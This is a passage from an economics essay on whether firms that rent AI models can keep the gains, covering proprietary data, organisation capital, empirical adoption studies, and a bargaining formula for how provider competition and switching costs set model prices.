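Whether better models make private data worth more or less to a firm depends partly on the error rate its customers will accept. Suppose a firm handles 10,000 cases a year, each mistake costs $20 to fix, and private data halves the number of mistakes. With a model that gets 30% of cases wrong, the data saves $30,000 a year. With a better model that gets 4% wrong, it saves only $4,000. But if customers insist that a person check every case, at $5 each, unless the error rate is 2% or less, the data also saves $50,000 in checking with the better model, because it lowers the error rate to 2%. With the worse model, it saves nothing on checking, because the error rate is still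 15%.

*Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the text used to train general models. In its theory, data is a commodity for a developer that wants a modest model, because a bit more computing can make up for mediocre text. Near the frontier, small improvements in data quality become far more valuable, and good data can command a premium. The theory concerns model makers, so it supports the point about adopters only by analogy.

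### Selling data to model makers

A firm with good data can also sell it to AI providers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, cites OpenAI's licence for the Associated Press's news stories and notes that data brokers such as LexisNexis increasingly sell data for uses that include training AI. According to the survey, some laboratories pay high prices because they are running out of fresh public text. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) cites reports from 2024 that put Reddit's data licences at $203 million and its deal with Google at $60 million.

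Most sellers have less bargaining power than Reddit, especially those whose material is a small, replaceable part of a large collection. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), a single work often adds almost no value to a huge training collection, so licensing works one at a time may never be profitable.

Providers also know more than data owners about what the data is worth. He and colleagues point out that a provider can run training experiments on a dataset to measure its quality, while the owner has only a rough idea. Suppose four archives look much the same to their owners, who each ask $3 million. Two are worth $5 million to the provider and two are worth $1 million. The provider buys the two more valuable archives and keeps $4 million that their owners didn't know they could have asked for. He and colleagues find that this advantage remains even if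 testing is costly and the owners bargain hard.

The law also affects the price, since a provider that can use text without permission has less reason to pay for it. The ruling against ROSS gives owners only limited help. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) in The Rio Times reports that the court distinguished ROSS's search tool from generative AI, and that two California judges found fair use for AI companies in June 2025.

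Selling data can also destroy the advantage it gave. Suppose a trade publisher has 2,000 subscribers who each pay $3,000 a year, for a total of $6 million, and a provider offers it $1 million a year to train on its archive. If more than a sixth of the subscribers then cancel because the model answers enough of their questions, the publisher loses money on the deal. *Non-Rival Data as Rival Products* (2025) describes another risk, that a buyer can combine the data with its own and get more out of it than the original owner could. Once a model has been trained on the archive, every competitor that rents the model benefits too.

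Withholding proprietary data protects a firm's advantage only if no other company can supply a good substitute. *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets* considers a hypothetical in which OpenAI enters the market for connected devices and an established specialist must decide whether to share its data. If another company in the market can sell OpenAI equally good data, a specialist that refuses to share loses its advantage anyway and gets no fee.

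### What a provider learns from its customers

Adopters can also pass on their expertise without being paid for it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* counts usage data among the main assets of American providers. Anthropic has extensive usage records from business customers, and OpenAI's large consumer base generates data on people's preferred answers, which developers use to steer a model's training. Suppose 50 law firms correct the same drafting mistake and their provider trains on the corrections. The next model drafts better for those firms, and equally well for competitors that never corrected anything. Each firm has given away very little, but together they have made part of their expertise available to all the provider's customers.

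In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms excluded customers' content from model training by default, while users of their consumer services had to opt out. An employee who pastes a client's file into a personal account may therefore lose the protection that the employer has paid for. Even under business terms, a provider can see which application companies are growing fastest, because it has to measure each customer's usage to bill accurately.

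Competitors can also learn from an adopter's product. In distillation, a developer asks a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* says that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has neither confirmed nor denied using such data in its K3 model. It argues that the value of usage data depends on how hard it is for others to extract, which is a technical and legal matter. The same applies to an adopter with a fine-tuned assistant on a public website. If its staff spent 4,000 hours writing 30,000 examples, a rival may get much of the benefit in a few days by asking the assistant 30,000 questions. Limiting how many questions each user can ask makes this slower and easier to spot.

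An adopter can keep its provider from seeing any of its data by running an open-weight model on its own machines. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* recounts that in July 2026 a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations argued in an open letter that open weights help customers keep control of the knowledge and capabilities they build. Some signatories have an interest in the matter because they develop open models or sell the computing to run them, but they are right on this point, since a provider can't learn from requests it never receives.

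## What firms can own besides data

A firm with no proprietary data may own something else that its rivals lack. General Electric, for example, took much of the CAT scanner market from EMI through its service staff and reputation. Such cases are the main objection to treating data as the most important asset. Firms that rent the same AI model could still profit from reputation, distribution (the means of reaching customers), a licence to practise, skilled staff or a way of working rebuilt around the model.

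### Protecting old profits and earning new ones

These assets can protect the profit a firm already makes without helping it keep any of the gain from AI. In the earlier example of two firms on a street, each charges $130, spends $100 on each customer and earns $15. Suppose customers would pay $15 more for A's service than for B's because A has the better reputation. In the formula this works like a $15 cost advantage, so A earns $20.40 and B earns $10.40. If both firms then rent the tool that saves $30 per customer, both prices fall by $30, so customers get the whole saving and A still earns $20.40.

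Firm A earns more from AI only if its asset makes the tool itself more useful. Suppose A and B have equal reputations, but A has reorganised its work and saves the full $30, while B has only handed out the tool and saves $12. A then earns $21.60 and B earns $9.60.

A licence can help a firm keep the gain from AI if licensing limits the number of competitors. In the model with firms around a circle, the number of firms doubled from five to ten when AI cut the fixed cost of entry to 30 cents per customer in the market. If the government issues only five licences, no other firm can enter and the markup stays at $6. Each firm then makes a profit of 90 cents per customer in the market, or $90,000 a year if 100,000 customers each buy once a year. A qualification that any competent person can earn protects firms much less. Even the five licence holders would pass on a saving in the cost of serving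 each customer, because they still compete on price.

Distribution matters most for new products. Suppose two companies sell the same AI reporting tool for $10 a month, spend $2 a month on computing for each customer, and keep each customer for six months. A company that sells it to its existing customers makes $48 on each buyer. A newcomer that spends $60 on advertising to win each customer loses $12. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, many new iPhone apps found almost no users, which suggests that reaching customers stays hard when writing software gets cheap.

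Skill is the hardest of these assets for a firm to own, because it belongs to the employee. An analyst who does twice as much with an outside AI model can ask for a raise or take the skill to a competitor. The firm keeps the benefit only to the extent that her skill depends on knowing its customers and systems.

### Organisation as the bottleneck

In the third of their *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that organisation matters more than model quality because intelligence is not the bottleneck in most applications. They identify four scarcer things: redesigned workflows, the authority to change how people work, proprietary data and the political ability to overcome resistance. Moving from a six-month-old model to the newest one adds little compared with any of these. They treat data as valuable but do not give it priority over the other three.

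One example is a tax authority that wants AI to flag suspected fraud. Existing models can already review past files, compare declarations and find anomalies. But the authority must legally justify every adverse decision, and taxpayers can appeal. Suppose the model flags 10,000 returns a year and the staff can justify and defend 4,000 decisions. A better model that flags 12,000 returns would not increase the number of cases the authority can complete. A new procedure that halves the time each decision takes would raise it to 8,000.

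From 2009 the United States spent $27 billion under the HITECH Act to digitise medical records. More than a decade later, doctors spent roughly half their day completing those records and about a quarter with patients.

The thesis holds best where the constraint is authority, such as who may sign a decision, and is weaker where the constraint is work that a better model could do. For example, if a new model can draft a justification that survives appeal, intelligence was part of the tax authority's bottleneck.

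A larger gap lies between this thesis and Garicano and Saa-Requejo's conclusion that the firms putting AI to work will capture the value. A tax authority has no competitors and makes no profit, so the example concerns how much value AI creates rather than who keeps it. Whether a firm keeps that value depends on whether its rivals can reorganise just as well. If every hospital redesigned its record-keeping equally well, patients and insurers would probably get most of the benefit.

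In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) reports executives saying that most companies have bought AI tools for their staff but have not yet worked out what to do next. A firm that does work it out could lead its competitors by years, though by less if consultants or departing employees take its new methods to them.

### Measuring organisation capital

Economists call this kind of knowledge organisation capital. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) defines it as lasting, firm-specific knowledge that a firm gains by doing the work and that makes production more efficient. An insurer builds organisation capital when its engineers turn the judgement of its best claims handlers into a system that everyone uses, but it builds little by automating one monthly report.

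Babina and colleagues measured a firm's investment in AI by the share of its employees with AI skills, from machine learning to the newest agents. They used job descriptions to identify the jobs that build organisation capital. Long (2026) reports in *Fact of the Week*, a summary from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that 58% of AI jobs built organisation capital, compared with 31% of other jobs. The share among AI jobs rose from about half in 2010 to nearly two-thirds in 2024, while the share among other jobs stayed around a third.

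From 2018 to 2024, productivity grew faster at American listed companies that invested more in AI. Long compares firms one standard deviation apart in how fast AI workers grew as a share of their staff. Over the six years, sales per worker grew 6.2 percentage points more at the firm where that share grew faster, and total factor productivity, which is output that a firm's labour and capital don't account for, grew 7.5 points more. If both firms had sold $400,000 per worker in 2018, the difference in sales growth would have come to $24,800 per worker by 2024. Babina and colleagues found no such link in the previous decade.

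The gains came from the AI jobs that build organisation capital. In *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a short account of the research for her university, Babina adds that the gains grew over several years and were especially strong at firms that started with less organisation capital.

This is the best evidence that reorganisation benefits firms, but it leaves doubts about those that rent AI. A company that buys chatbot subscriptions for everyone but hires no AI specialists counts as having invested nothing, so the results mainly describe firms that develop their own capabilities, perhaps on top of rented models. Higher productivity also doesn't prove higher profit, since in the two-firm example the shared tool cut both firms' costs and neither earned more.

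Organisation capital also overlaps with proprietary data. Babina's description of it includes knowledge held in a company's data, and one of her examples is a system that records proprietary knowledge. A firm with little or no proprietary data can therefore produce some by reorganising, for example by having claims handlers record why they reject each claim.

### Who adopts ChatGPT Enterprise

Firms that use ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's service for large organisations, all get their AI from the same provider. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) linked the service's usage records up to March 2026 to the financial accounts of American listed companies. Three of the five researchers work at OpenAI, and the other two were its paid contractors.

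OpenAI's early customers were much larger than other listed companies. Their median revenue was about $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for firms without an account. Their median workforce was 2,934, compared with 424. Companies in the top quarter of their industry by revenue were 7.2 percentage points more likely to adopt in a given year. The true gap is probably wider, because OpenAI limited the analysis to a random sample of its listed customers to protect commercial information.

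Early customers had also invested more in their organisations. Chatterji and colleagues added up each firm's past selling, general and administrative spending, which includes marketing, training and management, giving older spending less weight. Economists often use this total as a rough measure of organisation capital. They used the 2021 figure, which predates ChatGPT, so the service can't have caused it. A firm with about 2.7 times as much of this accumulated spending per employee was two percentage points more likely to adopt. When they left out technology companies and industries with heavy research spending, the estimate halved and was no longer statistically significant.

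Large companies were more likely to sign up for the service but used it less per employee. Among firms of similar size and industry, the half that generated the most text per employee tended to have higher market value per employee. This doesn't prove that heavy use made them more valuable, since successful firms may have more work that suits the tool. Revenue per employee did not reliably predict how intensively a customer used the service.

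Chatterji and colleagues conclude that generative AI could widen the differences between firms even though the same models are available to all of them. Big firms with more experience of managing change may be better at finding uses for the technology, helping staff and fitting it into existing work. The data show which firms adopted first, but not which gained most. A firm that adopts two years later can still catch up if its rivals learned nothing of lasting value from starting early. The study also excludes small private firms, and some of its "non-adopters" may have been paying for models from Anthropic or Google.

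### Evidence that small firms gain

Experiments in online retail provide some evidence that small sellers gain more. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers seven uses of generative AI that a large cross-border shopping platform tested between September 2023 and June 2024. In most of the tests, the platform randomly chose which shoppers saw the AI version. It kept prices the same.

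| Use | Result |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers questions before a purchase | Sales up 16.3% |
| Better interpretation of searches | Sales up 2.9% |
| Product descriptions | Sales up 2.1% |
| Marketing messages | Sales up 1.6%, not statistically significant |
| Titles for Google advertisements | Sales down 4.5%, not statistically significant |
| Help for sellers in payment disputes | 15% increase in success rate |
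| Live chat translation | Buyer satisfaction up 5.2% |

The gains depended on what the AI replaced. The chatbot's comparison group got an automatic message that no help was available. Compared with human agents, the chatbot alone did about as well, and a chatbot that could pass difficult questions to a person raised sales by 11.5%. AI-written descriptions raised sales by 6.5% for products whose original text had fewer than 50 words and made no significant difference to the others. Fang and colleagues attribute the poor advertising titles to a model that had not been fine-tuned for the job and left out the words shoppers search for, which suggests that data does matter.

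Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported in an earlier version of the paper that smaller and newer sellers gained disproportionately more. In the June 2026 revision, the estimates often favour those sellers, but most of the differences are statistically insignificant. The evidence is firmer that shoppers with less experience of the platform responded more to the AI versions.

Stronger evidence comes from *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, November 2026), a study of a Chinese e-commerce platform that in 2024 built generative AI into the software its sellers use to run their shops. The platform supplied both the models and what it had learned from data across all its sellers. Among sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan (about $700,000), Barwick and colleagues matched those that used the AI with similar ones that didn't. Adopters' monthly sales rose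 by 51.6%, mostly because they received 47% more orders, and the smallest firms had the largest proportional gains. The AI also seemed to enlarge the market rather than just move sales between shops.

These sellers gained from data that they did not own. But higher sales may not mean higher profit, and the platform could later take part of the gain by raising its fees. A small firm can also grow by a larger percentage than a big one and still fall further behind in sales. If a shop with monthly sales of 20,000 yuan grows by 60% and one with 400,000 grows by 20%, the first gains 12,000 yuan and the second gains 80,000.

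### When AI narrows gaps between firms

AI narrows the gap between firms when it gives weaker firms an ability they lack and can use right away. A shop with no staff to answer questions at night gains more from a chatbot than a shop with a night shift does.

The cost of fitting the tool into a firm's work, however, favors large firms, because much of it doesn't depend on the firm's size. Suppose a tool saves $30 per customer and costs $60,000 a year to connect and maintain. A firm with 20,000 customers comes out $540,000 ahead. A firm with 1,000 customers would lose $30,000, so it doesn't adopt the tool. If a software company instead builds the connection once for the whole industry and charges $5 per customer, the small firm comes out $25,000 ahead. The Chinese platform did the same for its sellers.

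AI advice widens gaps between firms when users need good judgement to act on it. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023) gave half of 640 small business owners in Kenya an adviser based on GPT-4. The owners reached it through WhatsApp and could ignore its suggestions (*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). The adviser had no effect on average, but owners who were already doing well gained just over 15%, while those who were doing badly did about 8% worse. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar answers, but differed in which advice they chose and how they carried it out. A better model than GPT-4 might give fewer suggestions that harm struggling businesses, so the size of the effect may be different in 2026.

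A firm's age may matter as well. *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on JPMorganChase Institute data covering 124,000 small businesses. Regular users of AI made about $47,000 more in a year, but firms at least eight years old saw no gain. Young firms may adapt more easily because they have fewer old routines to change. Owners who were already expanding may also be more likely to try AI, which could explain some of the difference.

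Firms with plenty of organisation capital were the first to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, but Babina found that firms with little of it gained most. Both findings can be true, because badly organised firms may have the most to gain from reorganising and also be the least likely to try. Gaps between firms would then widen while the technology spreads, and narrow later if the laggards start reorganising.

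### Building AI and buying it

Most firms buy AI from outside providers. In a survey, Baslandze, McClure and colleagues, economists mainly at the Atlanta and Richmond Federal Reserve Banks, found that adopting AI brought little new capital investment at the typical firm. They take this as a sign that adoption mostly means renting intangible capital.

In *Does Corporate Production of AI Innovation Create Value?* (2023, revised November 2025), Ahmadi, Kecskés and colleagues studied firms that build AI by counting the AI patents of American listed companies over three decades. They estimated the patents' causal effect using differences in research tax credits and in how much AI could affect each industry's work. A 10% increase in AI patents raised net income the following year by about 0.7% of total assets, or $7 million for a company with $1 billion in assets. By the second year the effect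 was no longer statistically significant.

The lasting benefit was lower risk. The same increase in patents cut the year-to-year swings in a firm's return on its assets by about 7% and the swings in its share price by about 2%, for at least five years. Ahmadi and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on firms that adopt AI, which found that these firms' shares became more sensitive to the wider market while their total risk stayed the same. They attribute the difference to a patent holder's ability to keep competitors from using its invention, which makes its results depend less on how other firms do. A firm that rents a tool its competitors can also rent doesn't have this protection.

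Most of these patents are older than the language models that firms now rent, and patents cover only some of the ways a firm can build AI. For example, a bank that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own machines but patents nothing is counted as not having built AI.

Manufacturers adopted industrial AI before rented language models were common, and their experience suggests that productivity can fall in the first years. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 and found that productivity fell before it rose. Adopters held more half-finished goods, bought robots and cut staff. Early adopters that got through the dip later grew faster on average, but this result leaves out those that did not, so it makes early adoption look better than it was.

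In her survey *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, which has the same title as her shorter account, Babina (2026) argues that such studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Depending on the dataset, they measure AI invention, AI use, in-house skills, outsourcing, or investors' beliefs rather than firms' activity. Yu and colleagues add another kind of evidence by scoring passages in annual reports, which show what companies choose to write about themselves.

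| Study | What counts as AI | What it is compared with | A firm that only rents AI counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babina and colleagues | Employees with AI skills | Productivity | A non-investor, unless it hires specialists |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | AI patents | Profit, risk and share returns | A non-producer |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Use of ChatGPT Enterprise | Size, market value and past spending | An adopter, if it rents this service |
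| Barwick and colleagues | Use of a platform's built-in tools | Sales | An adopter, if it uses these tools |

Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that workers can use AI when their firm has not adopted it, and that a firm can adopt it without its workers using it, so there is no single answer to whether a firm uses AI. They also found that firms which used AI more broadly performed better, though better-run firms may also be quicker to spread it.

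### The missing comparison

No study yet compares the effects of renting AI on firms with and without proprietary data. Eisfeldt and colleagues come closest by linking data to share returns, but firms that handle a lot of data may also be larger and better organised.

A proper test would need many separate markets, such as towns with two accountancy firms each. In some towns one firm would own data that is exclusive, effective and durable, and in others neither would. The firms would be similar in size and reputation and would rent the same model. They would start using it at different times for reasons unrelated to their prospects, perhaps because the provider opened its service region by region. Researchers would track prices and dollar profits for several years.

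To measure how much AI widened the profit gap between data owners and other firms, researchers would also need profits from before AI, because data owners probably earned more to begin with. Suppose a data owner's profit per customer rises from $20 to $26, while that of a firm in a town without a data owner rises from $15 to $16. The final gap is $10, but $5 of it existed before AI.

The towns have to be separate because a tool that raises one firm's profit can lower its rival's. When only A had the tool in the two-firm example, A's profit rose by $11.70 and B's fell by $8.30. A researcher who used B as the comparison would estimate that the tool raised A's profit by $20.

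A platform like the one Barwick and colleagues studied could run much of this test, since it already records each seller's sales and use of AI. It could switch on new tools in one product category at a time. It would still have to find out what each seller spends and which sellers hold customer records that it can't see.

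## How competition between providers sets the price

The claim's third premise is that a model provider can raise its price. But an adopter will pay no more than it would lose by refusing, which depends on its outside option, meaning what it would get if the negotiation failed. For most adopters, that is another provider's model.

### A formula for the price

A model's value to a firm, V, is the profit the firm would lose each year by going without any model, before subtracting the model's price. V can be large even if AI has never raised the firm's profit. In the two-firm example, B earned $15 with the tool, the same as before, but would have earned only $6.70 without it.

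The firm's provider spends c a year to serve it. A rival's model is worth V_alt to the firm, and the rival is willing to sell at its own cost, which is also c. Switching to the rival would cost the firm s.

If the firm stays and pays a price p, it keeps V − p and its provider earns p − c. If the talks fail, the firm moves and keeps V_alt − c − s, and its old provider earns nothing from it. Reaching an agreement therefore makes the two of them better off, taken together, by

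(V − c) − (V_alt − c − s) = (V − V_alt) + s

Economists usually assume that the two sides share this gain, an approach that goes back to a 1950 paper by John Nash. Nash's solution splits it equally here, and later versions allow unequal shares. If the provider's share is β, the price is

p = c + β[(V − V_alt) + s]

The provider can charge more than its cost only if its model suits this firm better than the next-best model does, or if switching providers is expensive.

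If V is $10 million, V_alt is $8 million, c and s are $1 million each, and β is ½, the gain from agreeing is $3 million. The price is then $2.5 million, and the firm keeps $7.5 million. If no other provider existed, refusing would leave the firm with nothing, so the gain from agreeing would be $9 million and the price $5.5 million. If a rival existed but switching cost $4 million, the price would be $4 million.

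The firm in this example never switches, but its switching cost raises its bill. When that cost, s, is $1 million, the firm pays an extra $500,000 each time it renews for a year. After two renewals, the extra payments equal what switching would have cost.

Small customers can't negotiate. A provider that sets a take-it-or-leave-it price captures the whole gain if it knows the most the customer will pay. In that case β is 1 and the price is $4 million. But a provider that posts one price for everybody has to account for differences in their switching costs. Suppose ten customers have a switching cost of $1 million and five have one of $4 million. At a price of $4 million, all fifteen stay and the provider earns $45 million above its costs. At $7 million, only the five stay and it earns $30 million. It will therefore charge $4 million, and the customers with low switching costs keep the price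 down for the others.

### Who gains when models improve

If both models become worth $4 million more to the firm, V − V_alt doesn't change and neither does the price. The firm keeps the whole improvement. If only its own provider's model improves, the price rises by $2 million and the two sides split the gain. (The formula covers only the division between provider and adopter. The adopter's own competitors may still force it to pass its part on to customers.)

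A firm benefits when a rival provider's model improves, even if the firm never uses that model. If the rival's model becomes worth $1 million more to the firm and its current provider's model does not improve, the firm keeps its provider and its price falls to $2 million.

A bigger improvement would make the firm leave. If the rival's model becomes worth $12 million, staying is worth at most $9 million, even if the old provider cuts its price to cost. The rival charges $1.5 million in the first year, which in effect pays half the firm's moving costs. A year later, the new provider raises its price to $2.5 million because the firm would have to spend money to leave again. Low introductory prices followed by increases are therefore to be expected when switching is costly, even without deception.

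Proprietary data affects the price through the same two terms. Suppose an insurer's claims files add $4 million to the value of any model that can use them. If the insurer can send the files to either provider with each question, V and V_alt both rise by $4 million, the price stays at $2.5 million, and the insurer keeps all the value its data adds. If it has instead used the files to fine-tune one provider's model, and repeating that work elsewhere would cost $3 million, its switching cost and the price it pays both rise to $4 million. The provider then collects $1.5 million a year of the value the data adds.

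| Case ($ million) | V | V_alt | s | Price | Firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 8 | 1 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| No other provider | 10 | none | none | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Higher switching cost | 10 | 8 | 4 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Both models improve by 4 | 14 | 12 | 1 | 2.5 | 11.5 |
| Only its provider's model improves by 4 | 14 | 8 | 1 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Only the rival's model improves by 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
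| Portable data worth 4 | 14 | 12 | 1 | 2.5 | 11.5 |
| Same data in a fine-tuned model | 14 | 12 | 4 | 4.0 | 10.0 |

### Models as a commodity

A commodity is a product that buyers treat as the same no matter who sells it, such as wheat of a given grade. If AI models are becoming commodities, V − V_alt is close to zero and providers have little power over price.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that switching costs are close to zero too. A program sends text to a provider's computers and gets text back, and they describe changing provider as "a configuration change". Facebook users can't easily leave because their friends are on it, but a company doesn't get better answers from a model because other companies use it. They also say that the customer keeps the fine-tuned model, which is true only if the customer tunes an open-weight model on its own machines.

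Narayanan and Kapur base a similar argument in *Up the Stack* on the Bertrand paradox. If two sellers offer the same product and each can serve the whole market, either can take all the customers by charging slightly less than the other. Even with only two sellers, this undercutting continues until the price equals the cost of one more unit. In the formula, V equals V_alt, s is zero and the price is c whatever the value of β.

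Narayanan and Kapur think that AI models come unusually close to these conditions. At least three companies have stayed at the frontier while spending similar amounts on training, and hundreds of public benchmarks let buyers see how similar the models are. A model provider can sell anywhere, unlike railways, which had local monopolies, and routing software such as OpenRouter's removes much of the work of switching providers. Narayanan and Kapur estimate that if selling access earned a net margin of 5%, providers would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion in annual revenue to recover the planned investment in AI within five years. Since that much revenue is implausible, they expect providers to seek their profits in products built on top of the models.

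Many companies host the same open-weight models, which allows a direct test of the paradox because their products are as close to identical as any in this market. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) compared these hosts on OpenRouter and found that prices for the same model differed widely. A host whose price was 10% higher served about 10% fewer tokens, whereas in the Bertrand model it would have served none. Some of the price gap reflects differences in speed and reliability, and OpenRouter's software chooses the host for many customers. Still, if sellers of the same model can charge different prices, sellers of different models should find it easier to do so.

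Competing providers also price leading models well above the cost of running them. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. The median gross margin they use is 73%, so 73 cents of each dollar of sales are left after paying to run the model. That money has to cover training, so it isn't all profit.

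The formula needs a small change to allow for this. If the rival charges r, the firm's outside option gets worse by r − c, and the price becomes

p = c + β[(V − V_alt) + s + (r − c)]

If the rival earns a 73% margin on a cost of $1 million, it charges $3.7 million, and the firm in the example pays about $3.85 million instead of $2.5 million. High margins at one provider therefore support high margins at the others, and the firm needs a third provider to push the rival's offer down.

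Narayanan and Kapur would reply that providers' current margins are temporary, and that early railways were profitable too. They concede that the Bertrand model leaves out switching costs. They may be right that margins will fall, but firms signing contracts in 2026 will pay prices that include current margins.

Buyers don't yet treat the models as interchangeable. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a 10% higher price goes with roughly 7% less usage, although they think the true response may be stronger. Capability has a much larger effect. In their sample, a model version one standard deviation more capable than another had about nine times its share of usage, other things equal.

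### When computing capacity is scarce

The Bertrand result also requires that each seller can serve every customer. Suppose two providers have identical models worth $10 million to each of 100 customers, and serving a customer costs $1 million. If each provider has enough chips for all 100, the price falls to $1 million. If each has enough for only 60, at least 40 customers are left for the more expensive provider, which can charge them the full $10 million and earn $360 million above its costs. Cutting its price to fill all 60 places makes sense only if it earns at least $6 million above cost on each customer, so neither provider will charge less than $7 million. If each could serve 90 customers, the minimum price would be $2 million.

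*Demand for LLMs* (2025), an early study by Andrey Fradkin, argues that limited capacity may stop any one provider from taking the whole market. Such limits keep several providers in business but also give them less reason to compete on price.

There is evidence that computing power is scarce. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite a March 2026 analysis of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading chips. AI chips took 9% of those lines' output in 2025 and were forecast to take 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. In *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, written for the German think tank cep, Küsters and Kullas (2026) found stronger competition between models than they had expected in 2024, but they still call computing the main bottleneck.

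SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, argues that scarcity will let providers keep high margins. Narayanan and Kapur disagree because they expect investment and more efficient software to end the shortage. They note that in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years and prices crashed.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo think that most of the profit from scarcity goes to the companies that make the chips and memory. Adopters can face higher prices regardless of who gets this profit. If more expensive chips raise every provider's cost by $1 million, the price in the original formula also rises by $1 million, even though no provider has gained bargaining power. But the adopter's competitors would also pay more, so customers would bear much of the increase.

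### The cost of leaving

Changing the address to which a program sends its requests takes minutes, but checking that the program still works takes much longer. An insurer that moves its claims assistant to another model has to rerun its test cases, rewrite instructions that relied on the old model's behavior and perhaps get its compliance staff to approve the result.

Zhang and colleagues found that even on OpenRouter, where a developer can change models by editing one line, usage took about five and a half weeks to move halfway to its new level after a change. They attribute the delay to testing and rebuilding. Much of this work costs the same however much a firm uses the model, so small users have the least reason to switch. If retesting costs $50,000 and a new model is 20% cheaper, a firm that spends $2 million a year on tokens would recover the cost in less than seven weeks, while one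 that spends $50,000 a year would need five years.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral announce when they will stop serving a model version. Zhang and colleagues found a median life of 16 months across 141 versions. Every adopter therefore has to retest regularly, even if it stays with the same provider.

A firm gets its best terms if it negotiates just before a forced upgrade, because the switching cost that matters in bargaining is how much more it costs to move to a rival than to stay. If $800,000 of the $1 million switching cost is for retesting, and the firm has to retest anyway because its provider is withdrawing the old version, the extra cost of leaving is only $200,000. In the original example, the price then falls from $2.5 million to $2.1 million.

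Other switching costs grow with use. Narayanan and Kapur point to things such as a model's memory of past conversations, indexes of the firm's documents and workflows that staff have built in the provider's software. Employees also get used to the quirks of one product. Küsters and Kullas note that users can't export their conversation data from one AI provider to another. A firm avoids most of these costs if it keeps its documents and instructions in its own systems, but not if its staff work in a provider's chat application. The OECD adds that security concerns could make switching more expensive as agents gain access to more of a company's systems.

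### How token prices have fallen

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and that competition became the main driver of price cuts in May 2024. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in the 2026 version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate that the price of a given level of intelligence fell roughly a thousandfold.

Providers rarely cut the price of a model they already sell. In the 2025 data, the price of a closed model changed in 1.8% of weeks, compared with 5.5% for open models. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at almost the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its customers got a better model rather than a lower price.

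Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects. They found that the price fell by 71% a year when they held quality constant. Prices rose by about 11% a year when they tracked the same versions from week to week and gave more weight to the popular ones. Two heavily used models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, started at promotional prices that went up after customers adopted the models. These introductory offers fit the formula's prediction for a customer who has just moved.

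A firm therefore benefits from falling prices only if it keeps moving to newer models. Suppose a job costs $1 million a year. A year later, a firm that has moved to a better-value model pays about $290,000 for the same quality, while one that stayed with the version it had tested still pays $1 million. The second firm is paying more than three times the market rate, even though its provider never raised the price.

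Buyers often spend the saving on better models. Zhang and colleagues found that the average price paid per token fell by only 17% a year. VentureBeat surveyed companies with at least 100 employees for its *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), and most didn't name the price of tokens as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure. The share that did rose from 11% in August 2026 to 23% in September, but companies' priorities probably didn't change that fast, so part of the jump may be due to who answered.

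### How concentrated the market is

The OECD counts 47 language model developers, and its count of active models rose from 22 to 453 between January 2024 and April 2026. Both counts overstate an adopter's choice, because the price in the formula depends on the second-best model for the firm's own work and on how cheaply the firm can get it. Weaker models don't affect the price unless one is cheap and good enough for the job.

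Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each company's percentage market share. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal companies. Du found that it fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years in the model market, which points to much stronger competition.

Newer spending data suggest the opposite. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, reports in its annual *2026* (2026) that companies were spending on AI at a rate of $177 billion a year. A Chinese news article about the report, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), gives the report's breakdown of what companies pay for direct access to models.

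| Provider | Share of spending, 2025 | Share of spending, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |

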